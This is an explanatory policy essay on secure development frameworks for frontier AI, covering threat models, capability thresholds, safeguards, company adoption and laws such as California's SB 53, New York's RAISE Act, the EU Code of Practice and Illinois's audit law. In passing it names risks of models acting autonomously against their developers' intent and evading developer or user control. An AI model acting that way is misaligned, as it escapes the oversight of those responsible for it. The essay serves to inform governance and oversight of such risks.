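# Secure Development Frameworks for Frontier AI: What They Should Contain, Which Risks They Cover and How Outsiders Can Check Them

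## What a secure development framework is and where the idea comes from

A secure development framework is a public document in which a company that builds frontier AI models explains how it identifies severe risks in them, how it tests for those risks, and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. The risks are mostly those that could cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model that acts outside its developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), a research synthesis with advisers from 30 countries, describes such documents as policies for how companies "plan to test, monitor, and control their most capable general-purpose models before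 deployment".

The term "secure development framework" comes from Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a legislative proposal from the company that makes the Claude models. Most other companies and lawmakers use different names for much the same thing, and "framework" here refers to all of them.

Each company writes its own framework, even where a law tells it which topics to cover. Anthropic named researchers, governments and the public as the readers of its framework. Rival companies also read these documents, as do the company's own staff, who have to apply them. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of possible harm that the company bases its tests on.

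A framework is easy to confuse with two other documents, the system card and the usage policy. A company publishes a system card when it releases a model, summarizing that model's tests, results and safeguards. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product, such as write malware. The framework covers all of the company's frontier models, including ones that do not exist yet, and it should let a reader of the system card work out whether a test result ought to have changed anything. *Advanced AI Framework*, a later proposal from Anthropic (2026), added a further document, a risk report at least every six months on the company's models taken together.

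### From a risk to a decision

Most frameworks use the same chain of reasoning, from a category of risk to a decision about a model. An invented example from computer security shows how it works.

The company starts with a risk category, here cyberattacks. It then writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to a given harm and who would be involved. For example, a criminal gang with ordinary programming skills might want to shut down a regional power company and demand a ransom. The gang can't do this now because it would need to find an unknown flaw in the control software, and none of its members can. A model that found such flaws and wrote working attack code would remove that obstacle. The model's uplift is how much more the gang can do with it than with the tools it already has. A model that only repeats what any search engine can find provides very little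 uplift.

The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. For the gang, the threshold might be the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended industrial software without expert help. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended thresholds concrete enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early, so that safeguards are ready before a model reaches the dangerous level.

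To test the model, the company might then build a copy of the power company's network, switch off the model's refusals, give it good tools and see how far it gets. Good tools matter because a test with poor ones can make a dangerous model look harmless. Drawing out everything a model can do is called elicitation, and METR found a commitment to it in seven of the twelve frameworks it compared.

If the model crosses the threshold, the company needs safeguards. To limit misuse, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch accounts for signs of an attack, or restrict the strongest version to vetted security firms. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can remove the refusals and run the model without the company's monitoring. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included safeguards on use, and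 eleven included security for the weights.

The last step is to decide whether to release the model, release it to a few users, hold it back or stop developing it. The UK government wanted companies to reassess the remaining risk at this point, because safeguards agreed in advance may turn out to be too weak. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and already during development for one at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case of limited release in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself.

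Several frameworks lack parts of this chain. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, and Cohere and NVIDIA put more weight on risks specific to a field of use, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination, than on catastrophe. METR's counts do not show whether the existing thresholds are precise enough to bind anyone.

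### How the name changed its meaning

The word "secure" in "secure development framework" comes from ordinary software engineering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The framework, subtitled "Recommendations for Mitigating the Risk of Software Vulnerabilities", gives guidance on writing programs with fewer flaws that attackers can exploit.

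In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* argued that producing and deploying a model is almost identical to building and deploying software, so the same rules should largely apply. It proposed combining NIST's framework with Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a standard for securing how software is built and delivered. Together, they would give every deployed model a chain of custody that traces it back to the company that developed it. Anthropic called the combination a "secure model development framework" and encouraged NIST to extend its own guidance to models. It also suggested that the US government write the two standards into its contracts with AI and cloud companies. Anthropic credited a similar approach, a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, with pushing software firms to invest heavily in NIST's practices to keep federal business.

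NIST extended its guidance in July 2024, after another executive order, this one on AI, had called for it. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapted the software framework for companies that make AI models or build them into products, and for organisations that acquire those products. The guidance still covered secure development in the software sense.

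A year later, Anthropic used nearly the same term to mean something else. In its July 2025 proposal, a secure development framework lays out how a company will "assess and mitigate unreasonable risk in a model". The risks must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from "misaligned model autonomy", meaning a model acting on its own towards goals its developers did not intend. The full text, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, abbreviates the term to SDF and would require companies to develop and follow one before they deploy a model.

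The danger in question shifted from attacks on the model in 2023, such as a spy stealing the weights or an intruder tampering with the code, to harm the model could do to the outside world in 2025. A company could follow all of NIST's guidance without ever asking whether its model helps someone build a weapon.

The two meanings are related, since a stolen model no longer has its maker's safeguards. That makes it odd that CSIS, comparing nine laws, bills and proposals, found security measures in all of them except Anthropic's, the only one with "secure" in the name of its central document. CSIS called the omission surprising.

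Anthropic did not explain why it chose the term "secure development framework". Its 2025 announcement cites neither NIST nor the 2023 post, so the link to them is only a reasonable guess from the wording. Its meaning is clearer, because Anthropic compared the document to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, all of which deal with severe risks from models. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal uses the term "safety framework" instead and adds a security programme.

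### From one company policy to twelve

This kind of document existed before its name did. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and in September of that year Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The British government then asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November. On 27 October it published a companion paper to those policies, which listed nine practices but prescribed none of them. The first, "responsible capability scaling", already had most of the chain described above: thresholds set in advance, safeguards tied to each one, and preparations to pause if the safeguards were missing.

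In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and so promised to publish a framework. Four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one, under these titles:

| Company | Title of the framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework |
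| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also assessed twelve frameworks. Bengio and colleagues reported at least twelve in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Bengio and colleagues list the same twelve names as METR in the same order.

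The rest of the Seoul signatories appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents. As of December 2025, six had published no such document: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR left out two others as borderline cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

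The count of twelve is now a year old, but no newer total seems to exist, and METR's comparison still gave that figure in late November 2026. The best later evidence is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published or updated fuller frameworks, but all five were already on METR's list. The institute told the other four, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish a full one. This suggests that little has changed among the best-known companies without a full framework. However, the index doesn't cover companies outside the nine, and California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so the true figure may well be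 higher than twelve.

Frameworks have also become harder to count because one company can now have two. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, lists a similar pair at OpenAI, the Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework (also the title of Microsoft's document). A framework can also go through several versions in a year. The November 2026 copy of METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the fifth version since February. Any claim about what "Anthropic's framework" commits the company to therefore needs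 to specify the document and version number.

Lawmakers and researchers use their own names for these documents. SB 53 calls the document a "frontier AI framework". METR (2025) titled its example document, which it based mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, "Safety and Security Framework". CSIS uses "safety and security protocol" for the versions in American state bills, and METR itself uses "frontier AI safety policy".

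### What the disagreement is about

All nine of the laws, bills and proposals that CSIS compared include a framework, its publication in some form, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. The disagreement is over what a framework must contain and how precise it must be, which risks it should cover, and who, if anyone, checks that the company follows it. The European code includes large-scale manipulation among the risks, while the American bills cover only events with many deaths or very large losses. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require companies to hire outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final text.

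The answers fall roughly into three camps. The disclosure view is that the law should make companies publish a framework of their own design and report truthfully on whether they follow it. The examination view is that outside bodies should set or approve the standards and check that companies meet them. The voluntary view is that the law should not compel companies to publish frameworks, or that companies and governments should keep the details between themselves. An organisation can move from one view to another. Anthropic's proposal of July 2025 fits the disclosure view almost exactly, but eleven months later the company asked for mandatory independent evaluation and set out ways for a government to block a dangerous model.

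## The case for publishing a framework and certifying compliance

The case for disclosure starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how best to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed transparency rules as an interim step because it expected agreement on safety standards and thorough test methods to take months or years. It thought rigid government standards would do more harm than good because "evaluation methods become outdated within months".

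Suppose a law required every developer to give its models a particular written virology exam and to add safeguards if a model scored above 80%. The questions might leak into training data, or researchers might discover that a high score is weak evidence that a model can help someone in a laboratory. Companies would still have to run the exam, and a company whose model scored 79% could claim to have met the legal standard. Under a disclosure law, a company could switch to a better test and publish the change. This is a good argument against writing test methods into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator choose the tests, since a regulator can usually update its rules faster than a legislature can pass a law.

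Anthropic also worried about freezing today's practices while companies are still working out what good practice is. If each company publishes its own framework, the others can copy what works. There is some evidence of this. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later built classifiers against bioweapon misuse similar to Anthropic's. But the British government was asking the same companies for published safety policies at about the same time, so it's hard to know how much Anthropic's example influenced them.

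Another argument for requiring publication by law is that a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Anthropic argued that a legal duty to publish would mean disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". In December 2025 it said that under California's new law companies could no longer abandon these commitments "quietly". The later wording is more accurate, because a company that has to publish a framework can still replace it with a weaker one. The law only ensures that people can find out, so the argument depends on customers, staff, journalists or legislators objecting when they do.

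A ban on false statements about compliance helps both whistleblowers and prosecutors. Whistleblower laws often protect employees who report that their employer is breaking the law. An engineer who learns that her company skipped a test it had promised to run may have no illegal act to report, because the promise was voluntary. If the law forbids companies to lie about following their frameworks, and her company has said that it ran the test, she can report that statement as a violation. Prosecutors also have a simpler case, because they can compare the company's statement with its records and don't have to persuade a court that the model was dangerous.

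Finally, disclosure could help settle whether stricter rules are necessary. Anthropic acknowledged that people disagree about whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks, and suggested that frameworks and system cards would give lawmakers some of the evidence they need. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes a similar case for California's approach, arguing that it builds evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. It leaves open whether companies' reports will be informative or become boilerplate.

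One reason for suspicion is that Anthropic proposed rules it would itself have to obey. The news site Axios called transparency rules a "light-touch" approach and noted that the Trump administration had no interest in strict ones. A proposal designed to suit both the industry and that administration might look much like this one. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, and Anthropic wasn't alone in making them. A group of academics and industry experts convened by California's governor endorsed what Anthropic later summarised as "trust but verify".

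### What the July 2025 proposal would let an outsider know

The full text is two pages long. Anthropic limited it to companies developing frontier models, as defined by a combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, annual revenue and R&D. The text gives no figures, but the announcement suggested about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending as examples. An outsider could often estimate a company's revenue and so guess whether the rules apply to it, but computing costs and test scores are harder to find out.

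The proposal covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and significant harm from models acting autonomously. It requires companies to mitigate only "unreasonable" risks, but doesn't define that word or specify how much harm counts as significant. It also omits cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, such as the criminal gang's attack on a power company in the earlier example, so a company could comply without addressing them.

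The framework would have to meet seven minimum standards:

1. It must identify the models it applies to. An outsider could then notice if a newly released model was missing.
2. It must describe how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including standards, capability evaluations and mitigations. Most of what an outsider could learn would come from this part. However, the text doesn't mention capability thresholds, so a company could perhaps describe its tests at length without saying which result would stop a release.
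3. It must address the process for modifying the framework, so readers might learn who can loosen it and whether the board has to agree.
4. It must identify a corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance. Regulators and journalists would know whom to ask when something went wrong.
5. It must describe how employees can raise concerns about the framework and what protects them from retaliation. This is mainly useful to staff, but outsiders could see whether a complaint has any route past the managers it concerns.
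6. It must require the company to confirm separately, before deploying a model, that it has implemented the framework and the policies that go with it. This should give investigators a statement to compare with internal records.
7. The company must keep copies of the framework and its updates for at least five years. An investigator could then work out which version applied when the company released a given model.

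The company would publish the framework on its own website. The duty covers the framework under which the company is "currently" developing and evaluating models, so anyone who wanted older versions might have to save them.

The company would also publish a system card with each new model, and whenever it gave an existing model a substantial new capability. Readers could compare the card with the framework, but a summary of a test rarely contains enough detail to judge whether the company ran the test well.

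The company must then certify publicly that it has complied. The value of this requirement is mostly legal. A company that could otherwise avoid lying by staying silent must certify truthfully, admit a failure or make a false statement that an attorney general can pursue. The certification is still only the company's own claim, so it adds no evidence that the tests took place.

Companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything whose disclosure would materially compromise public safety or a model's security. They would have to briefly identify each redaction and justify it. Outsiders would know that something was missing and roughly why, but the redactions would still limit how far they could check the rest.

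The enforcement part prohibits intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, though the text sets no amount, and the company would have 30 days to cure a violation. A right to cure makes sense for a missing document, which the company can publish, but less sense when a company has released a model without the tests it promised. Running the tests a month later might satisfy the law, but people would have been using the model in the meantime. A quick cure could also prevent a court case, which would show outsiders more than the certificate did.

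Neither page requires an outside audit or reports of safety incidents.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. It also set penalties of up to 10% of computing costs for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its successor, SB 53, dropped all of these. An analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", and Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what many frontier companies already did.

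Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) resembles Anthropic's proposal but is more specific in most places.

| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers above thresholds still to be set | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; framework required only from those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
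| Catastrophic risk | CBRN threats, and significant harm from models acting against their developers' and users' intent | Foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed type |
| Contents of framework | Seven minimum standards | Ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment, security of weights, incident response and internal use |
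| Review | A process for modifying the framework | At least once a year |
| Notice of changes | No deadline | New version and justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Report on each model | System card | Transparency report, which may form part of a system card |
| Reports to government | None | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule; critical safety incidents within 15 days |
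| Certification | Public self-certification | No separate certificate |
| False statements | Ban on intentionally false or materially misleading ones about compliance | Ban on materially false or misleading ones about risk or compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith |
| Penalties | Civil penalties of unstated size, after 30 days to cure | Up to $1 million per violation, with no cure period |
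| Required audit | None | None |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm is large enough and comes from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The gang's attack on the power company therefore also seems to fall outside SB 53, because the gang would be directing the model. The statute also excludes information already available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, which is close to the idea of uplift. By June 2026 Anthropic was recommending a definition in line with California's, in the same proposal that called for mandatory outside testing.

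The ten topics cover most of the steps between identifying a risk and deciding what to do about it. A company must describe how it defines thresholds and applies mitigations, and how it reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Covering internal use improves on Anthropic's text, which ties most of its duties to deployment. But the statute only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and doesn't say where any threshold should be. The company must also describe its approach to using third parties, but that approach could presumably be modest, so Brookings's claim that frameworks must "include independent assessments" is doubtful.

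SB 53 has no certificate, but it goes further than the pure disclosure view by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty even if it admits the breach. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. The penalty is small. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity may worry developers more, and critics have already accused companies of breaching the law.

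SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that retaliation contributed to, say, her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which already covers reports of illegal conduct. Anthropic said the ban on false statements would work in roughly this way, with existing whistleblower law protecting employees who report them.

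Outsiders see little of what companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. The incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risks are exempt from California's public records law. The office's first annual report, which will contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, isn't due until 1 January 2027. So it is too early to judge whether disclosure will produce good evidence for later rules, even though the law has been in force for almost a year.

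### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a stricter bill and ended up with a law close to California's. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

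The original RAISE Act would have prohibited companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* says it also required an annual independent audit. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits both the prohibition and the audit, and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It uses California's thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten topics, but has no whistleblower section.

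Some of the remaining differences are small but could matter. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's wording might help an attorney general who thinks a framework is too vague. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

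The biggest difference is that New York created an office to run the law and gave it power to make rules. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. This partly answers the worry that legal requirements go out of date, because the office can change what companies must disclose without waiting for the legislature. In the governor's press release, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire), Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, called the law the strongest AI transparency law in the country.

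New York has since prepared to enforce the RAISE Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. A new centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If those reviews have any consequences, New York will have moved some way towards the examination view without requiring an audit.

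### A framework written for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The document covers CBRN threats, cyber offence, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers for evaluating models against these risks and explains how the company mitigates them, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. These subjects follow the statute's list fairly closely. Anthropic's announcement doesn't limit cyber offence to attacks a model carries out unsupervised, so the framework may well cover more than SB 53 requires.

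Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains voluntary, so the legal consequences of breaking a promise depend on whether it appears there or in the Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic promised in the Frontier Compliance Framework to show a safety report to an outside reviewer and then didn't, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. If the promise was only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have broken its own policy but probably not the law. If the company falsely claimed to have shown the reviewer the report, it wouldn't matter which document contained the promise, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

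The distinction between the two documents may be less clear than this suggests. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title, and Anthropic's voluntary policy also describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic has said it addresses the legal requirements through "public documentation including its Frontier Compliance Framework", so other documents could also count.

Having two documents lets a company try out ambitious commitments without risking a penalty each time one proves unworkable. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic changed its voluntary policy so that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could request external review of the company's risk reports. SB 53 does not require this. But having two documents also weakens the argument about backsliding. The law prevents Anthropic from quietly dropping its compliance framework,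 but the more ambitious promises may be in the voluntary policy, which the company remains free to change.

### The precedent of federal software suppliers

The US government has tried self-certification on a large scale with ordinary software. The 2021 executive order on cybersecurity led the White House Office of Management and Budget to issue memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022. The memorandum required federal agencies to use software only if its producer attested to following NIST's secure development practices. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, released a standard attestation form in March 2024. Agencies were due to collect the forms for critical software from that June and for other software from September.

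The form covered some of NIST's practices, such as securing the systems a company uses to build software and checking the code for vulnerabilities. The chief executive or a designated employee signed it, and a wilfully false statement could be a federal crime. A supplier that couldn't attest to a practice could explain what it was doing instead and give the agency a plan for fixing the gap. Suppliers could also submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor instead of their own attestation, but they usually didn't have to.

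An order President Biden issued in January 2025 would have required suppliers to submit evidence and CISA to validate their attestations. President Trump removed those provisions in June. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the attestation requirement itself through memorandum M-26-05, because it considered the requirement burdensome and thought it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

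This is a discouraging precedent for certification, since the requirement lasted less than two years after agencies began collecting forms. But the comparison with AI frameworks is loose. Suppliers were attesting to practices chosen by NIST, not to a standard of their own design. They also sent their forms to the government and had no duty to publish them, so the episode provides little evidence on whether publication works. The withdrawal was one administration's judgement about costs and benefits, and it does not show that the forms failed to make software safer.

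The episode does show that a legal requirement can disappear. The software rule rested on an executive order and a memorandum, which a new administration could cancel without Congress. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes, so removing them would take a vote of the state legislature, a court ruling or a federal law that overrides them.

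## The case for outside standards and independent examiners

Under a disclosure law, the same company writes the standard, tests its model against it and reports the result. Supporters of the examination view object that a company can write a weak standard and meet it, and that readers of the published document can't tell whether the company followed it.

Suppose two companies build equally capable models, and both have frameworks that cover cyberattacks. The first promises to hold back any model that breaks into well-defended industrial software in at least one of twenty attempts. The second promises "appropriate measures" if a model "substantially increases" the risk of an attack. Both models succeed in three of twenty attempts. The first company has to delay its release, while the second can decide that the increase wasn't substantial, release its model and truthfully certify that it followed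 its framework. The first company now has a commercial reason to loosen its own wording before the next release.

Stricter wording would not fix the other problem. If the second company copied the first one's promise, it could run the twenty attempts with poor tools, or on an early version of the model, and report twenty failures. The report would be accurate, but a reader could not tell that the test was a bad one. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sees the same weakness in a proposal from OpenAI. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company would write the framework, write the report and then decide what to redact from it.

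An audit can find what ordinary users miss. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, describes how American Airlines opened its flight-booking program to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president didn't deny it, and said the airline had built the system to gain this advantage.

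Supporters of disclosure can plausibly reply that publicity hurts companies whose frameworks are vague, since any reader can see and criticise the wording. That argument is much weaker for badly run tests, so the case for an outside examiner is stronger than the case for an outside standard. The main laws and proposals mostly reflect this and leave companies to write their own frameworks.

| Law or proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What happens on failure |
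|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | The Code sets the procedure; the company decides what level of risk is acceptable and must justify it | The European Commission's AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | Under the EU's AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | The company, on topics listed in the statute | An independent auditor, once a year | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
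| Great American AI Act, discussion draft in Congress, June 2026 | The company writes the framework; the auditor also judges whether it is adequate | A federally licensed auditor, twice a year | Referral to the Attorney General or another federal agency |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | The company writes the framework; the evaluator makes its own assessment of the risk | An independent evaluator, with a government agency reviewing the results | Fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
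| OpenAI's proposal, June 2026 | The company writes the framework; a federal centre develops the evaluations | The federal centre before release, and an independent auditor once a year | The company must publish the findings and its response, but can still release the model |

None of these defines in advance a single level of danger at which every company must hold a model back. A shared scale that required the same safeguards for the same test result at every company would deal with weak frameworks more directly, but people would first have to agree on the tests.

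### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to give companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties apply either way, so a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It also sends the AI Office a report on each covered model, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. In the report, the company explains how it assessed the model's risks, what it found in testing and which safeguards it chose. It doesn't need the AI Office to approve either document before it releases the model. The company must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to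 one that has already gone through the process safely, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The public may see much less. A company has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public could therefore learn less from the documents published for Europe than from those published for California, even though European officials see far more than Californian ones.

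Giving the full documents to officials with legal powers is a reasonable answer to the problem of hidden conduct. The Commission can demand further information, evaluate a model itself and ultimately order a company to withdraw it. Weak standards are harder to fix this way, because the company still chooses how much risk is acceptable, although it has to defend that choice to an official who can compare it with its rivals' choices. The Commission's power to fine these companies was due to begin only in August 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly the AI Office will enforce the rules.

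### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require an outside audit of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported the bill. The law uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten topics for a framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework, when the audit requirement also begins.

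The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to retain an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

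The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. The report must explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have any real authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

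An Illinois auditor should be able to catch the company that ran its twenty attempts with poor tools if the company had promised good ones in its framework. The auditor could do much less if the company had promised only "appropriate measures". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". An auditor who has to sign a report might press a company to explain what a vague promise means, but the law doesn't require the company to make the promise more specific.

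The redactions could also be a problem. Under the statute, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the audit report on request, but "with redactions". Another provision exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have thought officials might sometimes get one. If officials usually see only the redacted version, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows what the company removed.

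The Illinois law lets only the attorney general sue for penalties, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release. A critical audit isn't a violation in itself, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the company broke its framework.

An annual audit is also slow for this industry. A company could release a model in February and replace it in September, before the auditor had written anything about it. One alternative is to keep examiners inside the company year-round, much as federal inspectors work inside American slaughterhouses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a government introduction to slaughter inspection and METR's argument that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

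### Standards and auditors that don't exist yet

Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but none may exist for frontier AI. In a letter opposing California's AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for such complicated work.

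This objection has less force against an audit of compliance, because an auditor doesn't need a theory of catastrophic risk to check whether a promised test took place, which version of the model the company tested, or whether the responsible officer saw the result before release. Auditors in other fields examine records and internal controls like these all the time. The objection has more force when the auditor must decide whether the test was any good, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She thinks there are none even for measuring cyber and CBRN abilities.

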